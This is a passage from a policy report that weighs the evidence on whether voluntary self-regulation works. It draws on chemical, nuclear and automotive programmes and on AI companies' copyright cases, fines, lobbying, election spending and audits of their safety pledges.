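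Because companies choose whether to join, the researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. A company joins for all its plants at once. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join. Its plant in Louisiana then belongs to a member too, although local conditions there haven't changed. If membership helps, pollution should fall at the Louisiana plant as well.

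The method assumes that events in New Jersey affect Louisiana only through membership, which could be wrong. If Dow paid for a clean-up in New Jersey by postponing one in Louisiana, the calculation would wrongly attribute the delay to Responsible Care. The size of the estimate also depends on choices about data and method. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no reduction in pollution per employee on average, and found increases of 7 to 9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution in only some of its calculations. Neither version supports the claim that the programme reduced pollution.

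They also pointed out a flaw in the data that King and Lenox used to estimate how much each plant produced. Plants had to report their output as a ratio to the previous year's, but a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Responsible Care seems to have done better at reducing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran compared 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. To estimate this effect, they relied on companies that had joined because regulators were pressing them about pollution. But that pressure, rather than membership, might have reduced accidents by making managers more careful about everything.

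If both results are right, the same companies under the same programme had fewer accidents and polluted more. Their incentives could explain this. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and gets into the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A voluntary programme may therefore work best against harms that companies already want to avoid. If so, AI companies' promises to prevent a spectacular failure deserve more confidence than their promises about slow or scattered harm. But a chemical company learns from many small accidents, while an AI company may get no warning before a large one.

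### What outside certification adds

All these figures date from when Responsible Care companies graded themselves, or very soon after. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In 2005 the programme began requiring every participant to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

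King was pleased with the changes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. Praise from a former critic is some evidence of improvement, but it does not show whether emissions fell. The association also changed its codes, security rules and auditing within a few years, so it would be hard to credit any later improvement to the auditors alone.

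By 2018, more than 300,000 firms in 171 countries had adopted ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Firms can choose to have outside auditors certify them. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) reviewed the research on the standard. One early study found that certified facilities cut their emissions slightly more than others, but most of the literature found that certified facilities' emissions were similar or worse. Auditors check whether a company has a system for managing its environmental impact, and a company with an excellent system can still pollute. Similarly, an AI company with a weak framework could pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that framework.

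### Inspectors and the threat of law

Some promises to self-regulate are associated with better behaviour. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They examined which of the facilities that had promised to police themselves went on to comply better with the law.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a bad compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, so the promise was least useful at the facilities that most needed to improve. The main weakness of this evidence is that regulators don't choose whom to watch at random, so closely watched facilities may differ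 from others in ways that also affect whether they keep the promise.

Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut toxic releases more where the threat of a law was greater. This need not contradict the finding about threats, because the two studies are about different kinds of threat. A company may make a serious effort when stricter laws look likely, but very little when an official demands a promise within days. Maxwell and colleagues also measured the threat indirectly, by how many people belonged to conservation groups. Where more people belong to such groups, a company's customers and employees probably care more about pollution too, and the pressure could be coming from them.

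Aragón-Correa and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion after reviewing empirical studies in the leading management journals. They found that mandatory rules typically had a strong effect on companies' environmental performance, while voluntary programmes on their own were unlikely to achieve much. The few studies that examined both together all found positive results. Managers who expected stricter rules also tended to act before the rules arrived.

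The review also has findings about sincerity. Companies that joined a programme early often improved, but their earlier records seemed to explain this better than membership did. Companies that joined late cared mainly about looking legitimate. In a study of multinationals by two of the reviewers and a colleague, companies that talked more about their environmental programmes made less real progress. Outsiders might therefore learn something about a company from its being first to publish a safety framework, even if the framework didn't change its behaviour.

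The review wrongly cites King and Lenox as showing that companies known for good environmental performance are more likely to join voluntary programmes. Their result for Responsible Care was the reverse. Other studies in the review did find that companies with poor compliance records were less likely to join some programmes, so adverse selection isn't universal. The review also combines studies of very different schemes, and most of those studies looked at a single programme.

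### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees told its history in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry.

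INPO sends teams of experienced staff, some borrowed from other operators, to examine how each plant runs. It grades the plants and shows chief executives how theirs compare, which embarrasses those with the lowest grades in front of peers whose opinion they care about. Poor grades can also affect a plant's insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. So a company that ignored its peers might have to deal with an agency that could stop its business.

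Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s. But every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that this problem is common in industries with few companies, where almost all of them tend to join at once. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators would have learned from the accident even without INPO. INPO's success is plausible, but the evidence for it is of a weaker kind than the evidence against Responsible Care.

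### The carmakers' braking pledge

In March 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all the light vehicles they sold in the United States by September 2022. The system brakes when the driver is about to hit the vehicle in front. These companies sold more than 99% of the country's new cars. They made the promise to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. NHTSA expected the promise to bring in the technology three years sooner than a regulation could.

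The two bodies regularly published the share of each company's vehicles that had the system, and in December 2023 IIHS announced that all twenty companies had reached the target of at least 95%. Meeting the target probably prevented many injuries, since IIHS had found that such systems cut rear-end crashes by about half.

This case also lacks a comparison group, and the technology was already spreading. IIHS had begun to reward carmakers for it in its safety ratings, which help to sell cars. The pledge was also modest, because a system could qualify by slowing the car somewhat in tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour. In 2024 NHTSA issued a much stricter rule, which would require new cars by September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' main trade association sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule.

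A company might have good engineering reasons to object to that rule. Still, keeping a cheap promise and then opposing an expensive law is what the commercial explanation predicts. The pledge shows that twenty competitors can reliably do what they said they would, but it is poor evidence that they acted out of concern for safety.

### Which of these conditions AI has

According to King, effective programmes share outside pressure (from campaigners or the threat of a law), clear and impartial evaluation, and forums where members can discuss problems and write new rules. The next table compares the two successes with early Responsible Care and with AI companies' frameworks.

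| | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | Braking pledge | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Inspectors from outside the plant | A federal agency and an insurers' institute | Mostly the company, with some outside testing |
| What failure brings | Gentle pressure from other members | Embarrassment, insurance problems, possible referral to the regulator | A bad public score | Damage to reputation, and legal penalties in some places |
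| Threat of law | Real but distant | A regulator that can already close plants | An agency that could write a rule | Some laws in force, others in dispute |
| Shared fate after an accident | Strong | Very strong | Weak | Uncertain |

Shared fate can't be enough on its own. Chemical companies had it after Bhopal, when most of the public didn't distinguish between them, yet Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' pollution cuts. King and Lenox suggested that this was because pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation, which a trade association can protect by influencing public opinion, whereas overfishing directly hurts the fishermen who do it. Voluntary standards also seem to reduce the fall in an industry's share prices after an accident, even for companies that never joined. In AI, a minor failure at one company might send customers to its rivals, while a catastrophe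 would probably bring strict laws for all of them.

Some governments can now enforce AI companies' frameworks, which gives those frameworks part of the government backing that INPO had. But nuclear operators had to satisfy an agency with its own technical rules and inspectors, while AI companies still write most of their own requirements.

The braking pledge worked partly because anyone could count the cars fitted with the brakes. Some AI promises are almost as easy to check, such as publishing a framework or a report on a new model. A promise to stop training when a model becomes too dangerous is much harder to check, because people first have to agree on how dangerous the model is. It also requires more of a company than the braking pledge did, since carmakers never had to stop selling cars.

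The lack of competition among nuclear operators may be the hardest condition to reproduce. When INPO began, most American operators were local monopolies whose prices the government regulated, so an operator in Pennsylvania lost little by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor more safely. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from a rival would see their most valuable secrets. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need inspectors who don't work for any of the companies, and a government agency that could act on their findings.

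## How AI companies treated existing law and lobbied on new law

Until recently AI companies had no safety laws to obey, but copyright, privacy and pollution laws applied to them from the start. Their conduct under those laws shows how well they fit the early stages of the speed-over-compliance pattern. Their lobbying on safety bills is more direct evidence of whether their safety commitments are sincere, because a company that wants the whole industry to be careful should want a law that requires care.

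### Pirated books

Books are among the most useful texts for training language models, and in 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded millions of them from pirate sites. Three authors sued in 2024 (Bartz v. Anthropic), and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled partly for each side. According to his summary, reproduced by Barry Sookman (2025), training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use. But the company had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent "central library", which held more than 7 million books according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Wins Key Ruling on AI Training in Authors’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

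Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog". For legal reasons, the company later became less keen on training on pirated books, but it kept them. It then spent millions of dollars on printed books to scan.

Anthropic argued that downloading the books was lawful because it did so for a lawful purpose, training. OpenAI and Meta have also argued that training on unlicensed work is legal and that AI can't function without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). Alsup agreed with Anthropic on training, which matters most to the business. The company's position was a bit like that of Uber, which was probably right that it needed no taxi permits but ignored other rules that clearly applied to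 it.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over copying books, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers only past copying, so authors can still sue over what Claude writes. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals, two of them from law firms that want a share of the fees, and separate lawsuits by about 100 authors and publishers who opted out.

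Buying 7 million books would have cost $140 million at a guessed price of $20 each, so Anthropic paid more than ten times what it had saved when it settled. But buying and scanning the books would also have taken time, and in 2021 Anthropic was a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI. The settlement also removed the risk that a jury could award up to $150,000 per book for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion in total.

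The case against Meta is still going. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge found that Meta's training on thirteen authors' books was fair use, though on a record with no evidence of market harm (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026)). The plaintiffs also say that Meta shared pirated books with other people, because it downloaded them through BitTorrent, whose users upload files to each other. Meta calls the uploading "part-and-parcel" of a fair use (Van der Sar, *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*). According to an internal memo that became public in 2025, Meta's AI team had permission to use one pirate library after "escalation to MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who made such decisions (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*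 (2026)).

The book cases are fairly good evidence about reliability, since they show what two companies did when obeying the law would have slowed them down. But none of the evidence here shows that the companies' fears about AI are fake, because someone can be terrified of engineered pandemics and still not care about copyright.

### ChatGPT and the Italian fine

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before it had an office in the European Union. In March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the service for about a month, and in late 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's data "without having an adequate legal basis" (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*) and had not notified the regulator of the fault.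 OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times what the company had earned in Italy during the period, and pointed out that it had worked with the Garante to restore the service.

The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 without examining the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The court held that the Garante had lost jurisdiction because OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. Under EU rules, a company answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main establishment. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final penalty of its kind that a European privacy regulator had imposed over generative AI.

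ChatGPT became one of the world's most popular products before any European court had decided whether OpenAI built it lawfully, and OpenAI benefited from that delay. Most large American technology companies have an Irish subsidiary, so it would be a stretch to call OpenAI's an escape.

### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis in 2024 and brought in gas turbines to power it. The civil rights organisation NAACP and an environmental law group accused it of running 26 of them without the air permits that federal law requires (EHN's *Elon Musk's xAI faces lawsuit over unpermitted gas turbines*). The company then built a second plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. It had 18 turbines there in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).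 The NAACP sued over that plant in April 2026, and xAI went on adding turbines. It installed 11 between mid-May and early June, the plaintiffs told Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says*.

xAI has a better defence than Uber had. Uber treated regulators' silence as "tacit approval", whereas Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permit, because the turbines sat on trailers and would each stay less than a year. A federal judge rejected this reading on 30 October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but said it did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. However, the plaintiffs' lawyers say that the federal Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026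 that large turbines like these need permits (Earthjustice, *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*). Most of the growth at Southaven seems to have come after that.

Uber grew "too big to ban" by winning riders who would complain to politicians, while xAI has a more powerful customer in the US government. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in the NAACP's lawsuit over its data center gas turbines, citing national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). In October xAI told an appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations". By the end of that month the trial court had refused requests from both xAI and the government to dismiss the case, but the government has asked again (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*).

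### What the companies asked lawmakers for

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the models that cost the most to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents, and bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, became similar to SB 53 after the governor negotiated changes. The EU's AI Act goes further, and a 2025 code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with it.

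OpenAI's position on regulation has changed several times. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then took the remark back within days. In June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. In March 2025, it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By 2026, OpenAI was proposing shared safety checks.

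There is a reasonable case for federal rules, because a developer sells the same model in every state. That case would be more convincing coming from OpenAI if it had backed a federal bill as strict as the state bill it opposed. Altman may also have sincerely changed his mind about licensing as Chinese competitors caught up. That would fit the explanation that competition overrides concern about safety, but a company that never wanted a licensing agency could have behaved the same way.

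OpenAI's treatment of Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, is harder to excuse. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for its messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk, who was suing the company, was funding its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Anthropic's lobbying has been more consistent with its warnings, though less so than its reputation suggests. In July 2024 it asked California to remove the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state penalise a developer before any harm had occurred, an odd request from a company that fears irreversible harm. It argued that nobody yet knew what good rules looked like, so the state should let companies experiment and hold them liable for the results. After legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei wrote to Newsom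 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Amodei argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, since it already published a framework and the law would make its rivals publish one too. If 90% of sincere companies in that position would endorse the law, and 60% of commercially motivated ones would (these are guesses again), the endorsement raises the chance that a company is sincere only from 50% to 60%. In a related criticism, Williams and Freund argued in 2026 that if competition prevents Anthropic from keeping strict promises alone, it should be pushing harder for strict law, and that its efforts "seem to lag behind" that logic.

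Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, but Google signed the EU's code of practice, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, although xAI would have had to comply with it. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading companies also urged Newsom to sign the bill, in several cases against their employer's position. We would expect such disagreement if motives differ within a company.

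NOTUS reported that attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the first. The White House tried again in March 2026. According to Gallagher, its recommendations would override state laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level.

### Anthropic's second framework

Just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law therefore enforces Anthropic's vague framework but not its detailed policy. The company said the older policy would remain its voluntary standard and could go beyond the law's requirements.

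Gallagher sees this as a company minimising its commitments, but the law's incentives may explain it better. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking promises that the developer wrote, so any competent lawyer would advise promising less in the enforceable document. A company that wanted others to be able to rely on it could have promised more anyway, but Anthropic didn't. Even if Anthropic had submitted its full policy, it could still have dropped the pause commitment, because the law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

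The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, so the maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue. By Patell and Guest's test, a fine this size could not bind a company that has a valuable model to release. The law may do more to keep companies honest than to make them cautious, since it also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and being caught in a lie could hurt a company much more than the fine.

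### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies' executives and investors also spent heavily on elections, much as the cryptocurrency industry had done through Fairshake. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 to push for light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). By April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind it, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M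 ready for the midterms* (2026).

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could use Bores's defeat to warn other legislators against writing similar laws, but the candidate who beat him didn't oppose such laws.

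OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act when the governor signed it. Six months later, money from its president, Brockman, was helping to defeat one of the law's authors. In November, Brockman and Altman published their essay on keeping people in control of AI. Brockman gave the money himself, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI as a company wants, and he might sincerely want limits on AI but think that states are the wrong bodies to set them. But critics of the industry had predicted exactly this combination of general support for restraint and hard opposition to a particular restraint.

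AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats but gained little in the November elections. The most they spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's general election money went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same habit in crypto funds, which pad their win rates by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

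### Would the rules keep rivals out?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them, for instance by keeping competitors out, which people call regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". One way to test the charge is to check whom each rule would burden.

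| Rule | Who has the main duties | Who escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing proposal (2023) | Developers of models above some level of capability | Developers of weaker models |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers that spend over $100 million training a model, or over $10 million adapting one | Everyone else |
| SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Start-ups, though those with models that large have some lighter duties |
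| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Developers of smaller models, who still have paperwork |

The charge doesn't fit SB 53 well. The law doesn't require a start-up to write a safety framework until it earns half a billion dollars a year, and by then it can afford the staff. The companies that have to comply are Anthropic and its largest rivals. The law might give Anthropic a small advantage over rivals that had promised less, but it hardly keeps new companies out of the market.

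Licensing fits better, because a company with billions in the bank can wait six months for approval, while a newcomer that has to raise money every year may not be able to. SB 1047 is in between. It exempted small companies, but many of them build on models that Meta and others release for free. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill's liability rules would make developers stop releasing those models. The worry was reasonable, and the drafters narrowed the bill in response.

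Companies can also capture a law by supplying its contents. Williams and Freund note that companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The states made an existing practice of the leading companies compulsory but still let those companies decide what their frameworks require. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good standards into law. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but thinks the companies shouldn't either, and points to American accounting rules, which an independent board writes under a federal regulator's supervision. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield have proposed a similar system in which the government would set goals and license private regulators to work out how to meet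 them.

Overriding state laws could also be a form of capture. Leading the Future says candidates should support a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Supporters of a national framework reasonably argue that fifty different laws would burden small companies most. But the framework the White House proposed in March 2026 would contain almost no safety duties, and the largest developers would be among those who benefit most.

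Warnings about AI can expose companies to lawsuits, although Sacks's accusation also implies that they are good for business. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders saying that their technology could threaten humanity. The suit may well fail, but a chief executive who says such things in public gives future plaintiffs material to use, which makes the warnings slightly more credible.

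### Where Uber and Binance are poor guides

AI executives have been saying for years, in some cases since before they had a product to sell, something like "this technology might kill everyone." Kalanick never said that about ride-sharing. The harms from Uber and Binance fell on other people: a bad Uber driver harms a passenger, and Binance's customers in Iran harmed people whom Zhao would never meet. An AI catastrophe would also harm the executives and their families, so they have a personal reason to avoid it. That reason doesn't guarantee safe behavior, because in the race model developed by Armstrong and colleagues, everyone fears disaster and still cuts corners on safety.

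Uber and Binance first broke laws that already covered their main business, then promised to behave better, usually under pressure. AI companies made their main safety promises before any AI safety law existed, and by 2023 several were asking for one. Asking early is not conclusive evidence of sincerity, since Sam Bankman-Fried did it too. But so far, no AI company has been found hiding anything like FTX's secret exemption for Alameda while asking for regulation.

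The comparison with ride-sharing and cryptocurrency works much better for how AI companies got what they needed to grow, such as text, personal data and electricity. They acted first and dealt with permission later, which harmed authors, users and neighbours. By the time courts ruled, Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay, the largest copyright payment in American history, and the US government was arguing for xAI. Anthropic also has the best record on safety legislation, which makes it hard to sort the companies into good and bad.

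### What lobbying records leave out

Federal lobbying reports list how much a company spent each quarter and which bills its lobbyists discussed, but not which side it took or what wording it asked for. Companies on opposite sides of a bill could therefore file identical reports. A company's position is even harder to see when it lobbies through a trade association, which can oppose a bill while its members say nothing.

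Political spending is only partly visible. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. One of the super PAC's affiliates doesn't have to name its donors. Neither does Public First Action, the Anthropic-funded nonprofit that campaigns for transparency in AI (Citation Needed's *Public First*).

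Complete records would still not show why companies acted as they did. Anthropic's $20 million gift, about nine hours of its revenue at the early 2026 rate, could have come from a sincere company or a cynical one. It would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it had supported rules that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors. Private documents are better evidence because they can be compared with the company's public statements at the time. Time obtained OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act through freedom of information requests to the European Commission. Without that paper, Altman's Senate testimony would have looked like OpenAI's whole position.

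## Audits of whether AI companies kept their promises

Several outside groups have checked whether AI companies kept their promises. Most had to work from documents the companies chose to publish, so their results partly measure how open each company is.

### Scoring the White House pledge

The most systematic check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all sixteen companies that signed eight voluntary commitments to the US government: seven in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. The paper split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow the pledge's wording. A company got a point for each indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence that it was keeping that part of the pledge; leaks and press reports didn't count.

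OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic got 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Apple came last with 13%, and the overall average was 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The study's own tables give full marks here to Palantir, a data analysis company, which would raise the average to 23%. The text counts Palantir as a zero.)

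One indicator for weight security illustrates the scoring. The companies had promised to limit access to weights to "those whose job function requires it". To get the point, a company had to state publicly that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft got the point, but Anthropic did not because its Responsible Scaling Policy described tools for managing access without specifically mentioning weights. Anthropic had earned the other two points for weight security, so it seems unlikely that it let every employee copy its models. With this point, it would have tied with OpenAI for first place.

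Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and disagreed 24% of the time before the whole team settled the differences. Two people guessing would have disagreed about half the time, because companies earned about half of the available points. The scoring was much better than guesswork but still involved a lot of judgement, which the researchers attributed partly to the pledge's vague wording. A gap of one or two points between companies therefore means little, but the gap between the Forum's members and the rest is too large to dismiss as a result of scoring judgements.

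A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but didn't publish evidence of it. The only evidence the companies had promised to publish was reports on their models. Companies usually have a reason to publicize good results, so silence should count against them to some extent. That argument is fairly strong for red-teaming but weak for security, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would also help a thief.

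Companies' own claims don't prove that they kept their promises either. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information about risks by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't say that they covered its AI.

Eight of the sixteen companies made no models that produce audio or images, so the researchers gave them full marks for labelling such content. Without those points, the average score falls from 53% to 50%.

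The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. Adobe got a point for working with other companies on ways to identify AI-generated content, based on the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it formed in 2019, four years before it signed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the pledge better. Researchers who studied Responsible Care could compare members with similar companies that hadn't joined, but nobody has scored xAI or Mistral, which never signed the White House pledge, on the same 30 indicators.

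### Cheap promises and costly ones

If the commercial explanation is right, companies are likely to have kept the promises that cost little or were good for business and neglected the others. The next table shows how many companies scored the point on some of the indicators. The last column is this report's rough judgement, not Wang and colleagues'.

| Promise | Companies with the point, out of 16 | What keeping it means for the company |
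|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 | Advertises the product |
| List inappropriate uses | 15 | Offers some legal protection |
| Report the model's limitations | 12 | Slightly unflattering |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 | Takes expert work and may be embarrassing |
| Red-team every risk the pledge names | 2 | Takes a lot of specialist work |
| Share non-public risk information with the government | 2 | Lets officials examine its models |
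| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | Costs a large company little |

Companies generally did better on promises that helped them sell their products. All sixteen described their models' abilities, but four, including OpenAI, did not adequately describe the models' limitations.

Some results don't fit this pattern. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, although this would cost a large company very little. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, even though these rewards are also cheap and give the company useful information. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, which companies have strong commercial reasons to do, so many of those zeros probably reflect secrecy about security measures.

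Some indicators were also harder to meet than others. Almost any public description of a model's abilities earned the point for reporting capabilities, while the red-teaming point required tests for every listed risk, including whether a model could copy itself. The results fit the commercial explanation, but some of the difference in the table probably comes from how the researchers wrote their criteria.

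### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave nine companies school-style grades. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger protection against extreme risks from technology. It recruited seven outside experts, who graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
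|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival.

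These grades mostly measure how careful a company is by the reviewers' standards, not whether it keeps its word. A company could fail without having promised anything, and score lower than one that broke a very ambitious promise. Z.ai got a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, because the reviewers took Chinese regulation into account.

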